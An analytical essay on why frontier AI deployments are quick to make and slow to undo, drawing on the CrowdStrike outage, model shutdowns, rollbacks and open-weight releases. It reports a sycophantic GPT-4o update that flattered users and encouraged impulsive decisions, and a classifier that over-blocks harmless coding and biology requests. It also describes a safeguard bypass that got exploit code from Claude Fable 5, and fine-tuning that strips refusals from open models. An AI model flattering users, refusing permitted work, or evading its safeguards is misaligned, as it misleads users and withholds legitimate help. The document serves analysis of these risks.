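# Fast deployment and slow reversal in frontier AI

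## What makes a decision quick to take and slow to undo

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems of the day. Companies decide to release these systems, businesses and public agencies decide to rely on them, and developers sign contracts for the computers that run them. These decisions often take days or weeks, but undoing one can take months or years, and a few cannot be undone. The same asymmetry appeared long before AI in cars, power stations and ordinary software, and one software case has unusually good data on timing.

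### A faulty update in July 2024

The American security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches customers' computers for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its Windows sensors a new file of detection rules, and computers that loaded the file crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of the world's total.

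Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected afterwards but did not repair those that had already crashed. The sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that code there cannot fail and restart as an ordinary program can. When it fails, the whole computer stops. So at first someone had to go to each machine, restart it, delete the file and let it start again. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike senior vice president, told a congressional hearing in September 2024 that engineers then produced a USB disk that removed the file, and later a method that needed nobody at the machine (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025). Most of the recovery came after this second method was introduced. Meyers remembered it as arriving "within the next day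 or so", but CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) dates it to 22 July, three days after the crash.

By the afternoon of 24 July, Pacific time, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of the previous week's, and by 29 July it was about 99%. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% was indistinguishable from full recovery. Both percentages count all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so the repaired share of the crashed machines was probably lower. Near-complete recovery took between six and eleven days. Eleven days is about two hundred times as long as the faulty file was live.

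The new rules had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare them with. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this mismatch went unnoticed through months of testing and use. In the tests, and in the first rule sets that the company released in March and April, the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The July file was the first with a specific criterion in that field, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and crash. CrowdStrike had taken the earlier successes as evidence that the next release was safe, but none of them could have exposed the fault.

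CrowdStrike also released updates at two speeds. New versions of the sensor itself went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules went out 10 to 12 times a day, to all customers in one session, because the company classed them as configuration data rather than code. That classification was a poor guide to how much damage a mistake could do, since a small data file that the kernel reads can stop a computer just as a bad program can.

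### Commitment, reversal and what is left over

A commitment is a decision that changes how hard it will be to do something else later. A reversal ends the commitment and restores, as far as possible, the situation before it. At 05:27 on 19 July, CrowdStrike had stopped the spread of damage from its update, but it had not yet reversed the update in this sense because the earlier situation still had to be restored.

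Reversal cost is everything that someone loses by reversing: direct spending, lost service, rebuilding, and payments that continue after the thing they pay for has gone. Direct spending on the July repair was large. Microsoft (2024) had more than 5,000 support engineers working on it around the clock, though the fault was in another company's product. Residual harm is the harm that remains after a reversal is complete. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones, along with cancelled surgeries and disruption at emergency call centres. Restarting every computer could not undo the disruption people had already suffered. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated losses of $5.4 billion, which a congressman cited at the hearing, but this is a single firm's figure and does not separate the cost of the repair from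 the residual harm.

Reversal time runs from the start of a problem to recovery and has four parts: someone has to detect the problem, someone with the authority has to decide to reverse, someone has to carry out the decision, and whatever depended on the old arrangement has to recover. CrowdStrike completed the first three within the 78 minutes, which it reports as one figure, and everything after that was recovery. The reversal was fast for the company's servers, and an observer who timed only the company's own actions would have called the whole reversal fast.

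The proportions will differ in other cases. A crashed computer is hard to overlook, so detection here took minutes at most once the harm began. The mismatch, however, had been in customers' sensors since 28 February, for 142 days. Harm that builds gradually, or that nobody measures, can go on for far longer before anyone considers a reversal.

### Models, weights and who holds the switch

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers. Weights are data stored in files, which matters for reversal because anyone with the files and suitable computers can run, copy or alter the model.

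A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls. People reach it through a website or an app, and other companies' software reaches it through an API (application programming interface), a channel for sending requests to the model and getting answers. Customers never hold the weights, and the developer can cut off their access. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, copy and run.

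During its outage, CrowdStrike could change what its own servers sent out at any time, but for the first three days it could do little about a file on a customer's machine if the machine would not start.

### Why undoing takes longer than doing

Copies are much easier to send out than to remove. One release put CrowdStrike's file on millions of computers, and each computer then had to be repaired separately. Removal can become much easier once somebody builds the right tool, as later happened with the CrowdStrike repairs. But that tool worked because every customer wanted the file gone. No tool helps when people want to keep what they downloaded, as they generally do if it is useful.

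Unlike copies, which are all alike, the things people build on top of a technology differ from place to place, and each has its own owner and schedule for change. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy whose work in the 1980s is still the standard reference, called the result entrenchment. As technologies come to depend on one another, changing one requires changing many others. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) list other things he said make a technology hard to change, including competition and dogmatism. Competing companies can become so intent on doing the same thing better that they stop exploring alternatives. Dogmatism is the ability of people with a stake in a technology to avoid criticism of it.

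A decision also becomes harder to undo as the old system disappears. An organisation that adopts a new system has little reason to keep paying for the previous one, so it sells the equipment, moves the staff and lets the skills lapse. Even if nobody meant the change to be permanent, going back then means rebuilding the old system, which takes time and money. CrowdStrike's customers avoided this problem because the previous rules still existed and worked.

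Committing money in advance also makes a decision slow to undo. Collingridge studied high-rise housing, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and found that all of them had long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. These features may bring economies of scale if the plan is right, but they make a wrong plan slow and expensive to correct. They can also hide the mistake. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build for a high forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the growth in consumption then seems to confirm the forecast.

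None of these causes makes reversal impossible by itself. People call a decision irreversible both when nothing could restore the earlier situation and when restoring it would cost more than anyone wants to pay. A useful test for telling these apart is whether an unlimited budget would help. With enough money, an organization can buy out a contract, rehire a department or send a technician to every computer in an airport, but it cannot give a patient back the weeks before a postponed operation or make strangers forget what they have read. Insurance, reserves and spare equipment are sensible preparation for expensive reversals, but when reversal is impossible, the only protection is to decide differently at the start. The distinction is less clear in practice. A hospital that cannot afford to rebuild its old system is about as stuck as one that could not rebuild it at any price, although somebody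 else could fund the first hospital's rebuilding.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". His example was the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and its place in society, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later, when those effects were plain, the car had become very hard to change.

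Collingridge proposed that people assume mistakes will happen and prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He thought it hopeless to try to get better at predicting the effects of new technologies. Standard decision theory weighs possible outcomes by their probabilities, but he argued that people deciding about a new technology cannot even list the outcomes. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes the definition: a decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and at little expense. In the terms above, such a decision has a short reversal time, a low reversal cost and little residual harm.

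Collingridge regarded two other rules as equivalent to this one: choose systems that are easy to control, and keep future options open. (Economists use "quasi-option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open while information is still arriving.) He acknowledged that following these rules is usually expensive. CrowdStrike's customers face a similar tradeoff. Since the outage, the company has released its detection rules gradually, a form of staged deployment, and customers may choose to wait for them. But Meyers told Congress that customers who wait go without the latest information about threats, so the careful ones lose some of the protection a security product is meant to provide.

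Croy objects that a developer cannot know how much to spend on catching and correcting errors. Nobody can spend everything on it, and the right amount depends on how frequent and severe the errors will be, which Collingridge says nobody can predict early on. If nobody in 1908 could foresee what cars would do to the air, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that a less flexible course can be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS.

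Collingridge's answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system itself, without knowing what will happen to it. The July outage suggests that he was partly right. On 18 July, an engineer who knew nothing of the missing 21st value could still have said that a file sent to every customer at once and read by the kernel would be hard to take back. But the engineer could not have said how likely a bad file was, or therefore how much delay was worth accepting to guard against one. Inspecting a system can show which of two commitments will be harder to undo, but deciding how much to give up for the easier one requires some forecast of what will go wrong. Croy has the stronger argument on that point.

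He also replies sensibly to the dilemma as a whole, arguing that most technologies are never as unfamiliar as the car was in 1908. The effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 because people had lived with gasoline cars for most of a century. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, likewise argues that the tension between knowledge and control varies in severity and character from one issue to another. If so, the question "is AI reversible?" is too broad to have a useful answer.

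Four commitments in frontier AI differ enough to need separate answers: releasing a model on the developer's own servers, publishing a model's weights, building a model into work that an organisation cannot do without, and contracting for computing power years before a company knows how much it will need. For each, the questions are how fast people make the commitment, how fast they can undo it, who can undo it, and what remains afterwards. It is easy to neglect the question of who can undo it. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty software update within 78 minutes, but most of the computers that needed repairing belonged to others.

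## Releasing a model on the developer's own servers

A developer can switch off a hosted model everywhere in an evening because, unlike CrowdStrike's faulty file, the model doesn't have to be removed from customers' machines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched off two models this way in June 2026. It took 19 days to bring back the more widely used one. Customers who have spent months building on a model could need longer than that to recover from losing it.

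### Cutting access and going back a version

A program that uses a hosted model includes the model's name, such as "claude-fable-5", in each API request. The developer's servers check whether the sender may use that model, then pass the request to machines that have its weights loaded in memory. To cut access, the developer changes the check so that requests with that name get an error. *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, a programmer's guide to the June shutdown, points out that sending them again does not help.

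In a rollback, the developer replaces a model with an earlier version but keeps its name. Engineers load the earlier version's weights onto machines and move requests to it, usually in steps so that they can catch faults. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, needed about 24 hours for a rollback in April 2025. The developer can make a partial fix faster by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chat service puts before every conversation, because this doesn't require changing the weights.

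A developer can bring back an old version only if it has machines to run it. The cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to their number, according to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), so a developer has good reason to give an old model's machines to its successor. Taking them back leaves fewer for the successor's users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained in August 2025 that only Pro subscribers could use GPT-4.5 because "it costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that models run on (quoted in Willison, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, 2025).

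Resellers add another step to withdrawing a model. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Claude Fable 5 through two services, as it explained at the launch (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operated one of them itself. The other, Amazon Bedrock, ran on AWS's infrastructure, and Anthropic had to ask AWS to end access there. Reuters reported AWS's announcement of the request in *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.

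Customers then have work of their own. Many programs have one model's name written directly into the code, and somebody must find and change every such line. *Total Recall*, from the technology research firm Forrester, advises companies to list all these places, including those inside software they buy from others, and to test a replacement before they need it. Changing a name may take a minute, but the new model will respond differently to the same prompt. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found, in posts by users who had lost a model, that people learn a model's quirks and build prompts and routines around its output. They have to redo much of that work for the new model.

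Developers' ordinary notice periods, which customers do not get in an emergency, give a rough idea of how long this takes. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to Gupta's *Anthropic models*. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

### Measures short of a shutdown

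A developer that finds a problem has gentler options than switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a list of them, borrowing from the way cybersecurity teams handle incidents. It has five kinds of measure:

- limits on who may use the model, by blocking some people or admitting only those on an approved list
- limits on how often, such as a cap on prompts per hour
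- limits on what the model can do, for example by filtering its outputs or preventing customers from training it further
- limits on what people may use it for, such as a ban on high-stakes applications
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it

Developers can combine these measures. In one hypothetical scenario, a company learns that people are using its model to destabilise a small country's government. It lowers the number of prompts users can send per hour, except for customers it has already approved, such as emergency services and energy firms. This slows the misuse while emergency services keep the software they use.

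None of this works once others have the weights, so O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to keep control of access and to be careful with partners who hold copies. They also wanted developers to warn customers in their contracts that restrictions might come, and to agree with them on a fallback for safety-critical work. They feared that without such preparation, companies would hesitate to withdraw a model that many others had built on. The earlier shutdowns they could cite in 2023 did not test this, because Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either.

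### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block help with possible cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, as a restricted preview had in April.

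At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control law to stop every foreign national from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. On O'Brien and colleagues' list, this was a limit on who may use the model, which sounds like the mildest kind of measure. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone's access to both models (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

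A developer can exclude only the people it can identify. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that paying customers are fairly easy to identify, but the people who use those customers' applications are much harder to identify. Forrester's analysts think Anthropic could have kept the models available to Americans if it had already collected proof of citizenship, though its resellers and business customers would have needed checks of their own.

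The shutdown was quick. Anthropic posted its suspension notice at 00:50 UTC, three and a half hours after the order arrived, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the company's status page. The AWS notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) followed 36 minutes later. Customers may have lost access a little before or after these announcements.

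Restoring access took much longer and happened in stages. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Fable 5 came back on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards. It had been off sale for 19 days, after three days on sale. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 was still limited to roughly 100 American organisations that week.

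The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Forrester cites, Fable 5 blocked a request to review some code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. The process took several manual steps. Fable 5 identified a number of software vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

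Anthropic objected that other models could do the same. It tested several on the same tasks and found that less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. The company also distinguished narrow bypasses, which unlock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. No tester had found a universal bypass for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that withdrawing models over narrow bypasses would halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to them.

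Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake, but anyone with access to the same models could repeat them. If the results are right, the shutdown did little to hinder attackers, who could have got the same help elsewhere. The order could still have been a reasonable precaution. Fable 5 had the same abilities as Mythos 5, restricted by classifiers, and officials may have worried more about what someone else might extract next than about what the researchers had already extracted. Anthropic itself had presented those abilities as dangerous, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher, Peter Girnus, who thought the company had made the government's case for it. Anthropic says the order gave no details and officials offered only verbal evidence, so most of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which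 disagreed with the order.

Anthropic's remedy was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so Fable 5 was more restricted when it returned in July than it had been before its withdrawal in June. Anthropic had already set the model's classifiers to block many probably innocent requests, so that a bypass would have to get through a wide margin before it reached anything harmful. The new classifier widened that margin. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's announcement has no figure for these false alarms, but within days some users were complaining that the model had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

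Forrester's analysts judged the disruption small, because most large companies had not yet built anything important on a three-day-old model. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), from the trade site The State of AI, gives a more negative account, describing sessions that failed midway at companies that had just adopted the model. Both accounts can be true, since sessions could fail on a Friday night without causing much lasting damage, but neither is based on a count of affected customers. Anthropic's losses are equally uncertain. During the ban, the forecaster FutureSearch lowered its pessimistic estimate of the company's value to about $627 billion. It raised that estimate to about $720 billion after the controls ended, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion throughout.

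The suspension is good evidence that a developer can cut off a hosted model worldwide within hours, including access through resellers. It tells us little about how disruptive a shutdown can be, because nearly everything that makes one disruptive was missing. Fable 5 was as new as Galactica had been. A close substitute, Opus 4.8, was already running, and Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to it. Anthropic could fix the problem by adding a filter, without retraining the model. The 19 days are no guide to what would have happened if the fault had been in the weights, or if the order had come a year later and covered every Claude model. They also don't measure technical work alone, since Anthropic was negotiating with the government throughout.

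### Two withdrawals at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was agreeing with users too readily, even endorsing their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began the rollback on Monday, which took about another day. The full rollback was complete around five days after the first release, and noticing the problem took the largest part of that time.

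According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a few expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly "off" before the launch. OpenAI released the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the pre-launch tests measured flattery, so good scores could not have ruled it out, much as CrowdStrike's tests could not have exposed its missing value. The users' approval was misleading evidence that the model was sound, because OpenAI had begun to train it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this training weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

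Other OpenAI rollbacks suggest that detecting a fault depends on measuring the right thing. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content from a new version of a smaller model, o4-mini, and the company withdrew that version within a week of release. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI accidentally reduced the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking on its "Extended" setting, and it restored the old level 25 days later, on 4 February. This kind of fault is easy to miss because a model that thinks a little less still gives plausible answers.

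In the other withdrawal, OpenAI removed a model that people wanted to keep. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT with no notice period, and old conversations switched to the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Users protested, and the next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it by default. Altman added that if OpenAI ever retired the model, it would give "plenty of notice".

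OpenAI reversed this quickly because it had removed GPT-4o only from ChatGPT's menu. Business customers could still use the model through the API, so machines were still running it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said one reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the demand, because only paying users had been able to choose it since August 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so the real number may well have been higher.

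### Attachment as a cost of reversal

People objected to losing GPT-4o for reasons that comparing test scores would not reveal. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts on the social network X that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on the model for work, such as a creative business built around it. About 27% expressed a personal bond, often in the language of friendship and bereavement. Lai also found that posts about the loss of choice were more likely to appeal to users' rights, and argues that this turned private complaints into a collective protest. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese users who expressed similar grief, including one who cried all morning.

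These numbers don't measure how common such attachment is. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a protest. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers a larger sample of 61,846 posts over eight months but selects them by the same hashtag. The protest does show that a fairly small group can place a real burden on a developer. OpenAI ran GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months, and it reworked the personality of two successor models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, in response to the complaints. Losing the model also hurt users, and a psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some of them might grieve as they would for a friend.

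Users' attachment to a model also takes time to form. The flattering update of April 2025 was live for only a few days and replaced a version that people already knew, so withdrawing it gave them back something familiar. By August, GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. Waiting for more evidence before withdrawing a model therefore makes the withdrawal harder, even if the developer signs no contracts and adds no customers in the meantime.

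Retiring a model is harder when users' attachment to it is itself the problem. OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to resist its retirement, which would make the bond a safety concern in its own right. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison summarises, argued that someone who relies on a chatbot for life advice may be hurt by losing it without warning, even if the chatbot should have been more careful all along. This concern supports giving users notice much more strongly than it supports keeping the model.

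OpenAI also tried a compromise. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the service could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. This limited GPT-4o's use in the situations that worried the company most but left it available for others. Many users saw this as removing the model by stealth, and it became one of the movement's grievances.

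### What a shutdown leaves behind

Switching off a hosted model stops new answers but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. Code that customers had saved from Fable 5 still ran on 13 June, and any mistakes in it remained, but the model that might have explained them was no longer available. An attacker who had used the model to find a flaw in someone's software could still have exploited it until the owner fixed it. Similarly, rolling back the flattering version of GPT-4o improved later conversations but could not undo what people had already done on its advice, which might include sending a resignation letter.

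Records help developers find such harm but do not undo it. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses, and it admitted that this policy hurt its relations with customers. A developer with such records can check after a shutdown who obtained what. Deleting all data immediately protects privacy better but makes misuse harder to trace.

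Imitations of a model can also outlast its shutdown. Anyone who has saved enough of a model's answers can use distillation, which means training another model to produce similar ones. Competitors can do this on a large scale. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some of GPT-4o's admirers tried it on a small scale, using the API to train their own versions in the weeks before its retirement. A copy made this way is usually less capable than the original, but the developer can't shut it down. Rivals had only three days to collect answers from Fable 5, compared with 21 months for GPT-4o.

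### Keeping the old weights

A retired model can return only if somebody still has its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released publicly or would release, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights costs little, and the promise means no retirement has to be final. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi points out that the promise ends with the company, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if that happens.

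Users cannot query a stored model, however, until the developer runs it on servers, and Anthropic has promised to do that for only one retired model. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, on request, to others through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic declines to commit to the same for other models, citing the cost of serving each one. The promise to keep weights therefore offers no immediate help to a business whose software has just stopped working.

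The promise also conflicts with destroying a model, the last item on O'Brien and colleagues' list. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken retirement easier to correct, but thieves can steal them, and later managers can put them back into use. Keeping them is clearly right if the developer withdrew the model because too few people would miss it. If the developer withdrew it as dangerous, it would have to weigh the chance that it was wrong about the danger against those risks.

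Which version a developer keeps also matters. OpenAI updated GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name. Business customers could use the later ChatGPT version through the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest" until OpenAI removed that option on 17 February 2026. Wu found in August that the newest fixed copy available dated from 20 November 2024. Customers could still get a model called GPT-4o, but it was older than the version people had campaigned to keep.

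## Publishing a model's weights

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o could not keep it running themselves, because only OpenAI and its partners held the weights. Had OpenAI published them, anyone with suitable computers could still run the version they liked, and OpenAI could not have retired it. A developer that publishes a model's weights and later finds the model dangerous cannot withdraw it either. Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 within hours only because every copy was on a server that it or a partner controlled.

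### What people download

In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model is 60.8 GiB, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training it took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. Anyone can download the trained model for free and run it on one H100. The smaller model needs 16 GB of memory, about as much as a good laptop has.

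The download leaves out much of what protects a hosted model. Filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and the staff who look for misuse stay with the developer, so a company that wants similar protection has to build it. The files do contain the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but anyone can weaken it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training.

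The files also have no link back to the developer, unlike CrowdStrike's sensor, which regularly fetches new files from the company. A developer that finds a fault can publish a better version, but each holder decides whether to use it, and people who were exploiting the fault will keep the old one. The developer cannot see what people ask their own copies, so after an incident it lacks the kind of records that Anthropic could search for Fable 5. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the *International AI Safety Report*'s conclusion that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

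Copies of a published model soon stop looking alike, as people put the files on other sites, compress them for smaller machines, fine-tune them for new jobs and publish the results under new names. Even a careful buyer may not know which model is inside a product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

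### Leaked and deleted weights

In February 2023 Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, for non-commercial use. About a week later somebody posted the files as a torrent, which lets downloaders pass files to one another without a central server. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded. Meta had not decided to publish LLaMA openly. A developer can make a model's weights permanently public by accident if it shares them with too many people.

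Runway, an American video and image software company, tried to undo a deliberate release. It had published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, and in August 2024 it removed the model from its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Copies stayed up elsewhere on the site, and people who had already saved the files were unaffected. The removal mostly inconvenienced people whose programs downloaded the model from Runway's page, because they had to find another source.

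A developer that regrets a release can still do what Runway did, stop running the model for customers, end technical support and keep its next model private. These steps affect companies that want help and regular updates much more than someone who needs only the existing model. Changing the licence also has limited effect. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which irrevocably permits people to use and modify the files, so stricter terms could apply only to later versions. Even if OpenAI could revoke the licence, people willing to violate it could keep using the files.

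A company can reverse its own decision to use an open model by deleting its copy, but nobody can make all the holders delete theirs.

### OpenAI's delays in 2025

OpenAI twice postponed its open-weight release. It had planned to publish in June 2025, but Altman delayed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reported. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, this time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Gizmodo (2025) quotes his explanation that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote "This one can't be deprecated" in a post quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

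OpenAI published the weights on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reported that this was the company's first open model since GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages. Once the weights were public, OpenAI could not roll back a mistake as it had rolled back the flattering version of GPT-4o, so the delay of three and a half weeks was worthwhile if the extra tests could have found such a mistake.

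### Testing what an attacker could make of the model

Developers had usually judged open models by how often they refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that such tests cover only the released version, which a determined attacker will change. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, made the changes themselves before the release, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They kept the resulting models private.

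They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch. First they trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it stayed about as capable as before. Then they used OpenAI's own methods to train separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at breaking into computers. They compared these versions with other companies' open models and with o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models.

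OpenAI classes a model's biological ability as "High" if the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and scored lower on the others. In tests with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the two models did about equally well on average. The fine-tuned gpt-oss remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Much of its improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from using a web browser.

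Fine-tuning barely helped with computer attacks. The fine-tuned model's small gain on professional-level hacking puzzles was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 could complete an attack on a practice network unaided. Most of its failures came from problems such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, which had little to do with security knowledge.

OpenAI let outsiders criticise the method but made the decision itself. Three reviewers, including SecureBio and the evaluation group METR, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent.

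This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it measures something closer to what the public will eventually have. But it can only find a lower limit on what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might make the model more capable. The developer of a hosted model could test it again next year and restrict access if the result had changed. But once the weights are public, as with gpt-oss, attackers can apply next year's methods too, and OpenAI can do nothing about the results. The problem is smaller in practice because better open models keep appearing, so few attackers will have much reason to improve an old one.

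### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Since nobody can add a safeguard to existing copies, the developer has to build in one that lasts. Most attempts have failed. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, by teaching the model to refuse or by disrupting how it processes dangerous topics. The knowledge stays in the weights, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that attackers can consistently recover it within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of examples.)

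To keep knowledge of dangerous biology out from the start, they trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on a full set of text and others on a set without documents on that subject. A simple filter searched every document for a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version removed every document with two or more of them, about 8 or 9% of the total. A gentler version passed some of these documents to a small AI classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

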